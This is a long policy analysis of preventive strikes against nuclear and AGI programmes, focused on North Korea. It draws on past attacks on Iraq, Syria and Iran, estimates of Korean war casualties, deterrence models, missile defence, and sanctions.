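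The draft treaty bases the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions". By the usual definition these actions would be preventive, because the draft allows them when work on superintelligence is imminent, even if an armed attack is not. Members could agree not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but they could not waive the rights of a state outside the treaty. Under Article 103, a UN member's duties under the Charter also take priority over its duties under any other treaty.

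The rule on chips would cover North Korea's likely route to AGI, since $20 million of smuggled hardware is far above the limit. The rest of the draft treaty applies less well to North Korea. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone has trained a system that can automate AI research, and they say controlling the use of existing models would need more invasive measures. If AGI already exists and North Korea has a copy, the treaty has failed at its main task. The draft's justification for force also concerns superintelligence, so it would not extend to an ordinary weapons programme in which AGI does some of the engineering.

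China's advance approval would still make a strike much less likely to grow into a war between the great powers, and the ban on regime change might help persuade Kim that the attackers were targeting only his chips. But he would have to believe this within minutes, relying on an unreliable warning system while bombs fell on his country, and neither China nor a treaty could guarantee that he would.

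## What past attacks achieved and what a Korean war would cost

Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and none of those countries has a nuclear weapon. In 1994 the United States planned to bomb North Korea's main nuclear complex but did not, and North Korea tested its first bomb 12 years later. This contrast is weaker evidence for preventive attack than it first seems, given how much time each attack gained and what the target's government did next.

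| Attack | Target | Result | Delay gained | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Osirak reactor | Reactor destroyed | Disputed, because a larger secret programme followed | 11 deaths, UN condemnation |
| United States on North Korea, 1994 (planned only) | Yongbyon complex | No attack; a deal froze plutonium production | About eight years, from the deal | No war |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | Reactor at al-Kibar | Reactor destroyed | 19 years so far | Few deaths, no retaliation |
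| Israel and United States on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other sites | Plants wrecked, but the enriched uranium probably survived | A few months to two years | More than 1,000 deaths |
| United States and Israel on Iran, from February 2026 | Leaders, armed forces, nuclear sites | Supreme leader dead, government still in power | Unknown | About 9,000 to 15,000 deaths, an oil crisis |

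### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, and every Israeli aircraft returned. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, which faced few other consequences. Supporters of the raid have treated it as the model of a successful preventive attack ever since.

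Braut-Hegghammer disputes this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She argues that the reactor was a poor source of weapons material, and that French staff and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to misuse it. Some Iraqi scientists wanted a weapon in 1981, but Iraq had no organised programme to build one. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him to work on a secret uranium enrichment programme with far more staff and money. If she is right, the attack removed a small danger but helped create a larger one that was hidden from outsiders.

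As defenders of the raid point out, Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it went to war with an American-led coalition over Kuwait. A government that mainly fears the next ten years might settle for that delay. But Iraq's own mismanagement caused much of it, and Israel could not have counted on that when it attacked.

Bombing did not destroy Iraq's secret programme either. When the 1991 Gulf War began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). After the war, inspectors found more than 20 and did most of the dismantling. They could do this only because Iraq had lost, so force contributed, but air strikes alone would have missed most of the programme.

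Israel's strike on Syria is the best example in favour of preventive attack. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in the eastern desert that North Korea had helped to build. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it because American intelligence agencies were sure it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel said nothing in public until 2018, which let President Bashar al-Assad deny that he had lost anything important and avoid having to retaliate. As far as outsiders know, Syria never rebuilt the reactor.

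The attack worked so well partly because Syria had put its whole nuclear program into one building, which it could not replace without foreign help. Syria had no stock of weapons material to hide and could not easily retaliate against Israel without starting a war it would lose. From 2011 it was also fighting a civil war. Few other targets have been as vulnerable, and governments that saw what happened to Syria have good reason to build several smaller sites instead, preferably underground.

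### The attack on Yongbyon that did not happen

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found evidence that North Korea had secretly separated plutonium at Yongbyon. North Korea refused them further access and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1994 South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, learned that the United States had a plan to bomb the complex. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) describes his response, largely from his memoir. He summoned the American ambassador, James Laney, and pleaded with him to stop the attack. He then told President Clinton that a war would kill countless people and wreck the South Korean economy, and that by allowing it he "would be committing a sin before history and the Korean people".

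Kim may have exaggerated his own part. William Perry, then US defence secretary, later said that a strike had been well down his list of options and that he had wanted to try sanctions first. Former president Jimmy Carter also flew to Pyongyang that month and got North Korea to agree to talks. The deal that followed in October froze plutonium production at Yongbyon until it collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme.

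Fourteen years after the crisis, Kim privately told an American diplomat that he regretted stopping the attack, according to a US embassy cable published by WikiLeaks. By then he knew how restraint had turned out, but he could not know how a war would have gone. It is also unclear whether bombing would have kept North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. US intelligence agencies believed in 1994 that the country might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons, and they did not know where that plutonium was. The uranium programme came later and used different sites.

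### Iran in June 2025

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by attacking three nuclear sites. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, including at least 14 nuclear scientists, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 in Israel.

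The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the day the bombing began Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Grossi, the agency's head, has said this could be enough for as many as ten nuclear bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that this stock probably survived the attacks. The attacks therefore hit the plants, which take longest to build, but probably left Iran with the uranium those plants had spent years producing.

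The attacks also led outsiders to lose most of what they knew about Iran's nuclear activities. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on steps to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November. Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

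Official estimates of the delay varied widely. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, put it at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. President Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" the programme, but in February 2026 he said Iran had restarted it. The United States attacked again eight months after the first campaign ended. It had other reasons too, but it would have had less need to hurry if it had been confident of a two-year delay.

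### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Trump said he wanted to change Iran's government, and warned of the danger of an Iranian nuclear weapon. He later narrowed his aims to a nuclear agreement and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open until the war. The attack was preventive by the usual definition, since neither the United States nor Israel had shown that Iran was about to attack, though Israel's defence minister called it "pre-emptive".

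On the first day of the Iran war, the United States attacked roughly 1,000 targets and Israel flew about 700 fighter sorties, according to *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026). The strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many other senior officials, but the government survived, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. Within hours of the first attacks, Iran was firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies around the Gulf. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz soon came to a standstill.

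Nobody has a reliable count of the dead. Counts for the whole region range from about 9,000 to 15,000. Human Rights Activists in Iran, a US-based group, had documented 3,636 deaths in the country by 7 April, at least 1,701 of them civilians. Other counts for Iran go as high as 7,650. On the first day, an American missile attack on a school in Minab killed 156 people, most of them children. Lebanon's health ministry has counted more than 4,000 dead in the fighting there between Israel and Hezbollah, Iran's ally. Israel has lost 73 people and the United States at least 23.

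The war has had several ceasefires but no settlement. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week truce on 8 April, which Trump later extended indefinitely. On 17 June the two governments released a memorandum that was supposed to end the war. Iran promised to dilute its enriched uranium in return for being allowed to sell oil again, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under accord with US* (2026). A final nuclear agreement would also have unlocked a $300 billion reconstruction fund. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) notes that the United States offered only to waive sanctions, not to end them permanently. Fighting resumed within days. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reports a new agreement to stop, but that ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships.

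By December the war had reached a stalemate. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, while the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and Iran claimed control of the strait. On 1 December Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was pressing for more military action.

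Phil Stewart's *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon's estimate of its own costs from the Iran war had grown by more than a quarter since July. By 20 November the estimate was $48.3 billion, excluding damage to American bases, according to Israel National News' *Iran war costs US $48.3 billion* (2026).

The damage to the world economy is much greater. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade passed through the Strait of Hormuz. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that closing it will reduce global growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The reduction would have been 0.9 points if other producers had not pumped more oil and countries had not drawn on their oil stocks. In a world economy of roughly $120 trillion,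 0.3 per cent is about $360 billion, or more than seven times the Pentagon's bill. The IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar, none of which chose this war, to shrink by more than a tenth.

The Republicans lost control of Congress in November, and Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war," according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Trump still defends the decision to go to war and says he would do it again.

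### Iran's uranium and the argument over a bomb

After two campaigns, outsiders know less about Iran's enriched uranium than they did before the first. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could say nothing about the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. Since the war began, its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from before the war had shown vehicles coming and going at the tunnel entrance, so Iran may have been moving some of the material.

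Diplomacy has not removed Iran's enriched uranium or reopened the bombed sites to inspectors. Iran said in November that the uranium would stay in the country (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). Ten days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran replies that it cannot be expected to open sites to inspection while other countries keep bombing them. It promised in June to dilute the material, but nobody outside Iran can confirm that it has diluted any.

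Iran still officially says it will not build a bomb. Zhou (2026), *8 takeaways from the US-Iran war*, reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian repeated this after the June memorandum but insisted on Iran's right to enrich uranium. Some officials had taken a different line even before the war. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, quotes Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Supreme Leader Khamenei, as saying on television in October 2025 that he would support developing a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. Four months later, the opening strikes of the war killed both Shamkhani and Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Outsiders do not know how firmly Khamenei's son holds to that ruling.

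Zhou, a retired Chinese colonel, argues that military strikes "cannot fix political problems", and compares them with the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran gave up about 97 per cent of its enriched uranium without a war. The comparison is fair, though critics of the deal reply that some of its limits would have expired and that it left Iran with the skill and equipment to start again. But Iran produced all of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent after Trump pulled out of the deal in 2018, and while the deal lasted, inspectors could say where the uranium was.

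### Do attacks slow a programme or spur it?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. It covers pairs of states from 1941 to 2000 and includes attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Governments were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if they had already fought the other state, if their foreign policies clashed, or if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. North Korea meets all three conditions for both the United States and South Korea.

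That study explains why governments attack. *Attacking the Atom* (2011), by the same two political scientists, examines the results of attacks from 1942 to 2007. It concludes that some delayed the target's programme but that the circumstances behind the successes would be hard to repeat. The cases include Allied raids on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's wartime nuclear research, and Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s. The cases are too few and too different for any statistical method to predict much about the next attack.

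Park and Kidron draw the bolder conclusion from the same history that Israel stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran because it was willing to use force and accept the consequences, while South Korea's refusal to take that risk let North Korea succeed. Kim Young-sam's two successors, Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun, also ruled out force before North Korea had a bomb. Other cases fit the argument. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and India considered bombing Pakistan's in the 1980s. Neither did, and China and Pakistan both got the bomb.

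But a government's willingness to attack depends on what it risks. Israel risked little when it bombed one reactor in Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, and another in Syria, whereas an attack on North Korea would have put South Korea's capital at risk. If governments mostly attack weak targets, those targets were already less likely to get nuclear weapons, so their weakness partly explains the failures attributed to the attacks. Iran is better evidence for Park and Kidron's argument, because Israel went to war knowing that missiles would hit its cities. It is still unclear whether Israel has stopped Iran, which Park and Kidron acknowledge with "for now" in their title. Weapons programmes have also ended without force. South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure, and Libya gave up its own in a negotiated deal.

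Other analysts argue that attacks persuade governments that only a bomb can protect them. Braut-Hegghammer's account of Iraq is the best evidence for this. North Korea's state media have made the same argument, pointing to the fates of Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. But even if attacks make governments want a bomb more, none of the countries whose programmes Israel or the United States bombed has yet built one.

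Both sides could be right, because an attack can reduce a country's ability to build a bomb while strengthening its wish to have one:

chance of a bomb by a given date = chance that leaders order one × chance that the programme finishes it in time

An example with invented figures shows how an attack can make a bomb less likely at first but more likely later. Without an attack, there is a 20 per cent chance that the leaders order a bomb, an 80 per cent chance that their scientists could finish it within two years, and near certainty that they could within ten. The chance of a bomb is then 16 per cent after two years and about 20 per cent after ten. If an attack raises the chance of an order to 50 per cent but lowers the chance of finishing to 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within ten, the chance of a bomb falls to 10 per cent after two years but doubles to 40 per cent after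 ten. The attacker can lower the long-term figure again only by continuing to attack, and each new campaign brings further losses and risks.

Israel killed scientists because their experience was hard to replace. If a weapons programme had copies of an AGI that could do much of the same work, killing its scientists would set it back less, and a larger share of any delay would come from destroying its plants.

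Evidence from inside the target governments would do most to settle the argument. Historians can date Saddam's decisions because they have interviewed his scientists and read captured Iraqi records, but nothing comparable exists for Iran. A written order to build a bomb, dated late 2025, would be strong evidence that the June attacks had spurred the programme, while one dated before the attacks would show that the attackers had been right about Iran's intentions. A full inspection would also help, because the attacks would look more successful if all 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium were still buried at Isfahan than if much of it had disappeared. Other countries' behaviour would provide further evidence. If Park and Kidron are right, fewer governments are likely to start nuclear programmes now that two campaigns have shown the risk of attack. If attacks mainly make governments feel unsafe,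 more are likely to start programmes and to hide them from the beginning.

### Why North Korea is a different target

No state has ever launched a preventive attack on the nuclear programme of a country that already had weapons it could fire back. Park and Kidron themselves say that an attack on North Korea is now "hardly thinkable", because it would almost certainly bring a nuclear response. Their argument is about a chance South Korea had in the 1990s and no longer has.

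To disarm North Korea, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every warhead at once. SIPRI estimates that the country has about 60. If the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. This calculation is too simple because it treats each warhead separately, when one undetected tunnel might hold several.

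A 95 per cent success rate is also very optimistic against mobile launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles, and the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* found no firm proof that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors are far better now, and AI can search their images much faster. But North Korea is mountainous and has many tunnels, and its newer solid-fuel missiles need less time in the open than a Scud did. In 2026 the United States and Israel had what Bennett calls unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were, but Iran still fired back within hours. Bennett thinks intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good. An attack on them could also set off the automatic nuclear strike that North Korean law requires.

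Seoul would be in danger even if North Korea had no nuclear weapons. The city is about 40 kilometres from the border at its nearest point, and roughly half of South Korea's people live in or around it. North Korea has spent decades placing guns and rocket launchers within range, many of them in hardened positions. Iran, by contrast, could hit Israel only with missiles and drones that had to travel more than 1,000 kilometres, which gave Israel time to shoot most of them down.

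Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in 2024 that obliges each to give the other military help without delay if a third country invades. Russia's 2025 treaty with Iran has no such promise, and Russia did not fight for Iran in either campaign. It might not fight for North Korea either, because much of its army is fighting in Ukraine, but it could send weapons or share satellite intelligence. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. It sent its army into the Korean War in 1950 when American forces approached its border, and American planners would have to allow for it doing so again.

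### Estimates of the dead

*The Two Koreas* (1997), by the journalist Don Oberdorfer, reports the first detailed modern estimates of the toll of a Korean war, which come from the 1994 crisis. American commanders expected 52,000 US and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. General Gary Luck, who commanded US forces in Korea, thought a full-scale war might kill a million people, as many as 100,000 of them American, and do more than $1 trillion of damage.

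In 2017, when Trump and Kim Jong Un were threatening each other, the Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* cited outside estimates that 30,000 to 300,000 people might die in the first days of fighting, even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. It also said that North Korean artillery might be able to fire 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul.

Roger Cavazos (2012), a former US Army intelligence officer, had already questioned such figures in *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*. He pointed out that only North Korea's longest-range guns can reach Seoul, that many of its shells fail to explode, and that firing immediately reveals the guns' positions. People would also take shelter after the first few minutes. He expected about 3,000 casualties in the opening minutes if North Korea aimed at military targets, and about 30,000 if it aimed at Seoul.

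*North Korean Conventional Artillery*, by Barnett and colleagues at RAND (2020), models five artillery attacks. The smallest, five minutes of fire at one factory, caused about 4,500 casualties, and the largest, an hour of fire at towns and cities near the border, caused more than 200,000. The best-known figures for nuclear war are from Michael Zagurek's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017). He assumed that North Korea fired 25 warheads at the two cities and that between 20 and 80 per cent of them worked.

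| Estimate | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US commanders, 1994 | Conventional war, first 90 days | 542,000 US and South Korean military casualties |
| Luck, 1994 | Full-scale war to the end | Up to 1 million dead |
| Cavazos, 2012 | Surprise artillery attack, opening minutes | 3,000 to 30,000 casualties |
| Congressional Research Service, 2017 | Conventional weapons only, first days | 30,000 to 300,000 dead |
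| Barnett and colleagues, 2020 | Artillery only, an hour at most | 4,500 to over 200,000 casualties |
| Zagurek, 2017 | 25 nuclear warheads fired at Seoul and Tokyo | About 400,000 to 2 million dead |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Some count only the dead, while others include the wounded, who usually outnumber the dead. The periods they cover range from a few minutes to a whole war. The main disagreement is over how long North Korea's guns would survive and whether it would aim them at civilians, and nobody can settle either point in advance.

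Zagurek's range works out to roughly 80,000 to 100,000 deaths for each warhead that explodes. If three warheads survived an attack and half of them worked, they would kill about 120,000 to 150,000 people. These figures assume warheads about as powerful as those North Korea had tested before September 2017. The weapon it tested that month was several times as powerful, so the figures may now be too low.

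The range is wide enough to change the answer in the decision test, where the invented attack saved 500,000 lives. If the war killed 30,000 people and there was a 30 per cent chance of a nuclear attack that killed 400,000, the expected toll would be 150,000. If the war killed 1 million and there was a 30 per cent chance of 2 million more deaths, the expected toll would be 1.6 million. The low figure assumes that the fighting stops within days, but the war in Iran has now lasted nine months.

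North Korea might also use one or two warheads instead of the 25 in Zagurek's scenario. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (2026) expects the risk of a limited North Korean nuclear attack to increase over the next ten years, and finds that the United States and its allies are not preparing for it well enough. A single warhead on a port or airbase might kill far fewer people, but the American president would have to choose between letting a nuclear attack succeed and retaliating against a country that might have more warheads in reserve.

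Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a full-scale war in Korea would cost the world about $4 trillion in its first year, or 3.9 per cent of global output. As a share of output, that is 13 times what the IMF expects the closure of the Strait of Hormuz to cost this year. Other countries can pump more oil, but they could not quickly replace South Korea's factories, which make most of the world's memory chips.

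Some American officials have hoped to avoid all this with an attack so small that Kim would not dare to respond. In late 2017 and early 2018 the Trump administration discussed what the press called a "bloody nose" strike, perhaps on a single missile site. Victor Cha, whom the White House had been considering as ambassador to Seoul, argued against it in The Washington Post in January 2018. He asked why supporters of the strike, who thought Kim was too reckless for ordinary deterrence to work, expected him to be sensible enough not to hit back.

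## Deterrence, missile defence and negotiation

North Korea has had nuclear weapons for 20 years without using them in war. In that time other governments have tried to deter it, build defences against its missiles, cut off its supplies and negotiate with it. These measures would not keep AGI out of the country, but they could limit what Kim Jong Un gained from better weapons and make him less likely to use them. They also avoid the deaths that a preventive attack would almost certainly cause.

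### The threat to end Kim's government

The United States and South Korea have publicly promised that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South "will result in the end of that regime". They already have the forces to carry out this threat, so it requires few extra resources. It also endangers the survival of Kim's regime, which US intelligence agencies think he values most.

Bennett thinks this threat has worked well in the past but that the Iran war has weakened it. Deterrence requires both the will and the ability to carry out a threat. Iran's government survived the killing of its supreme leader, which raised doubts about that ability. According to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, the Trump administration apparently expected either surrender or a popular uprising, but neither happened.

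The comparison with Iran has limits. The United States used conventional weapons there, but it could answer a nuclear attack on Seoul with nuclear weapons. Kim might also take little comfort in his government surviving if he did not. Even so, deterrence depends on what Kim believes, and he may believe he could hide for longer than Ali Khamenei did.

Threatening to kill Kim after a nuclear attack is dangerous because the same forces could also kill him before one. South Korea has talked openly since at least 2016 about targeting the North's leaders. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) says this probably contributed to North Korea's talk of automatic retaliation and of "preempting preemption", which means firing before an enemy's first strike can land. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* warns that even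 a long conventional air campaign could push Kim into using nuclear weapons, and that the Iran war may have made him more willing to use them.

### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

Some writers think superintelligence could let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advances in AI could "rupture the balance of power". Even a modest improvement in an attacker's abilities might matter. If AGI raised the chance of destroying each of 60 North Korean warheads from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all would rise from about 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰) to about 55 per cent (0.99⁶⁰).

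In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AGI would have this effect. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once or intercept nearly all of them in flight. The enemy would respond to either threat, and could do so without AGI by scattering its weapons, moving them at random, adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. In the example, if North Korea doubled its arsenal to 120 warheads, the chance of destroying them all would fall from 55 to 30 per cent. If it kept 60 but hid them well enough to cut the chance of destroying each one to 97 per cent, the chance of destroying them all would fall to 16 per cent.

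A disarming attack would also involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. An AGI could simulate the attack, but its operators would have no real attacks to check the simulation against. A president would not know whether the chance of destroying each warhead was 99 per cent or 97, and that difference could decide whether American cities were hit.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half South Korea's population, but invading it would be extremely dangerous. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which strength matters most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Kim would probably accept more risk to keep power than anyone else would to remove him. AGI could make the United States much stronger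 without changing how much each side cares about the outcome.

But Fearon's argument applies to states that have protected their nuclear forces well, and North Korea may not be one of them. It has few intercontinental missiles and no submarine-launched missile that outsiders consider operational. American AGI might therefore threaten North Korea's deterrent even if it could not threaten Russia's or China's.

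This would not necessarily make South Korea safer, because Kim might fire sooner if he feared losing his weapons. Fearon considers a planned disarming attack unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are right.

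A simple model connects this fear with Bennett's argument. Assume that Kim cares only about the survival of his government, which is certain if nobody attacks. He thinks there is a chance q that an attack is coming. His government has a chance W of surviving if he waits and the attack comes, and a chance F of surviving if he fires first. Waiting gives it a total chance of 1 − q + qW, so he does better by firing first if:

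q > (1 − F) ÷ (1 − W)

The table uses invented values to show how sure of an attack Kim would have to be before he fired.

| Kim's chance of surviving if he fires first (F) | His weapons would not survive an attack (W = 0) | Some would survive, so he could still bargain (W = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, because he believes the American threat | 95 per cent sure | He never fires first |
| 30 per cent, because he doubts it | 70 per cent sure | 93 per cent sure |

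In this model, Kim is most dangerous when he doubts the threat to end his government and expects to lose his weapons if he waits. If Bennett is right, the Iran war has raised F. American AGI could lower W by making his launchers easier to find, and raise q if he thought the United States wanted to use this advantage.

The United States could lower F by showing that it has a convincing response to nuclear use. Reassuring Kim about W would be harder, because any step that makes his weapons safer may also make him bolder. He will probably try to protect them himself, and some ways of doing so are risky. For example, scattering weapons among more officers makes them harder to destroy but increases the chance that somebody fires one by mistake.

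### Missile defence

Missile defence could save lives if deterrence failed, but a defender may need several interceptors for each missile. Victor Cha, a former American negotiator with North Korea, writes in *North Korea as It Is* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its own territory and may need as many as four for each incoming missile. Eleven missiles could therefore use up the whole stock. Cha says North Korea has 15 to 20 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, although it may not have a missile for each.

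The gap could get much wider. If North Korea has 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035, as US military intelligence thinks possible, the United States would need 200 interceptors to fire four at each. Current plans would give it 64, enough for 16 missiles.

The American interceptors have hit their targets in slightly more than half of their tests, which is why commanders would fire several at each missile. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of hitting and the shots were independent, four would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping a missile (1 − 0.45⁴). With four fired at each of 11 missiles, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that at least one missile got through. Real attacks could be harder to stop than test missiles, because North Korea would not announce the time and might use decoys.

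More interceptors would be expensive. The Pentagon's cost office estimated in 2021 that 31 of the next model would cost about $18 billion to develop, build and operate, or more than $500 million each. In May 2025 President Trump announced a much larger system called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit, and put its cost at $175 billion. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbiting interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. They would cost so much because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment.

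South Korea and Japan face many more missiles but have several layers of defence. Patriot batteries protect small areas at low altitude, the American THAAD system in South Korea works at higher altitudes, and Japanese Aegis warships can intercept missiles above the atmosphere. South Korea finished developing its own high-altitude interceptor, the L-SAM, in 2024. But Cha reports that the United States has been moving some Patriots and high-altitude defences from South Korea to the Middle East because of the war with Iran. He wants the three allies to share tracking data without delays, train against mixed attacks by missiles and drones, and make interceptors together.

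AI might help these defenders more than it helps North Korea. The defenders have to tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors within minutes, which requires good sensors and a lot of computing. The United States and its allies have far more of both. If AI raised each interceptor's chance of hitting its target from 55 to 80 per cent, two interceptors would stop a missile 96 per cent of the time, as four do now. The planned 64 interceptors could then deal with 32 missiles instead of 16.

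North Korea would use its AI to make the defenders' work harder. Fearon argues that as an attacker adds decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, tracking them soon becomes too complex for any computer. The attacker can also look for ways to deliver a bomb without a missile. Even an AI that aims interceptors perfectly is no use once they run out, so factories matter as much as compute. Fearon thinks the most important military effects of AGI may depend on which country best uses it to improve its defence industry. The United States and South Korea start with a great advantage there, though they would have to reorganise factories and purchasing rules to benefit from it.

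Missile defence is therefore more useful against a few missiles than against a large attack. If Kim wanted to fire a single missile at the United States as a warning, he would have to expect it to fail. But a defence that could stop only a few missiles might still frighten him, because an attacker could use it to stop the few of his missiles that survived a first strike. In the model, this would lower W.

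### Sanctions and interdiction

Export controls make weapons materials and parts harder to buy. The main supplier countries keep lists of sensitive goods, such as special metals, machine tools and electronics. Companies usually need a licence to export these goods to any country, and officials check whether the buyer is who it says it is. Since 2006 the UN Security Council has banned sales of listed nuclear and missile goods to North Korea. Later resolutions banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron and textiles and limited its oil imports, to leave it less money and fuel for weapons.

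Interdiction means stopping goods in transit. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts from A. Q. Khan's network to Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain, and it gave up its nuclear programme two months later. The seizure required good intelligence and a shipowner willing to cooperate. A train from Russia or China to North Korea crosses no third country, so no other country can stop it.

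Sanctions enforcement has weakened since Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts in March 2024. China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. It had named ships, companies and banks that broke sanctions, which helped governments decide whom to punish. That October, 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish without Russian or Chinese approval, but it has no UN mandate, and neither country accepts its authority.

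China and Russia also trade heavily with North Korea. Cha reports that North Korea's trade with China grew by 25 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Even the legal part of that trade brings in money and makes illegal cargo easier to hide. North Korea has received weapons, technology, fuel and food worth $7 billion to $14 billion from Russia, according to South Korean estimates in Brookings' *Rethinking North Korea diplomacy* (2026). That is a large sum for a country whose annual output is perhaps $30 billion. The arms trade between Russia and North Korea violates UN resolutions that Russia voted for.

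North Korea has also learned to live with isolation. It closed its border with China for more than three years during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the government survived. It can make many of its own weapons parts. Sanctions can therefore raise its costs but probably can't force Kim to disarm. They work better against a country that is starting a nuclear programme and still has to import most of the equipment.

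AGI could help smugglers find parts that are not on export-control lists, but it could also help officials notice when several small orders contain the parts for one machine. Officials would have better data than smugglers, from banks and customs, but only in countries willing to share it.

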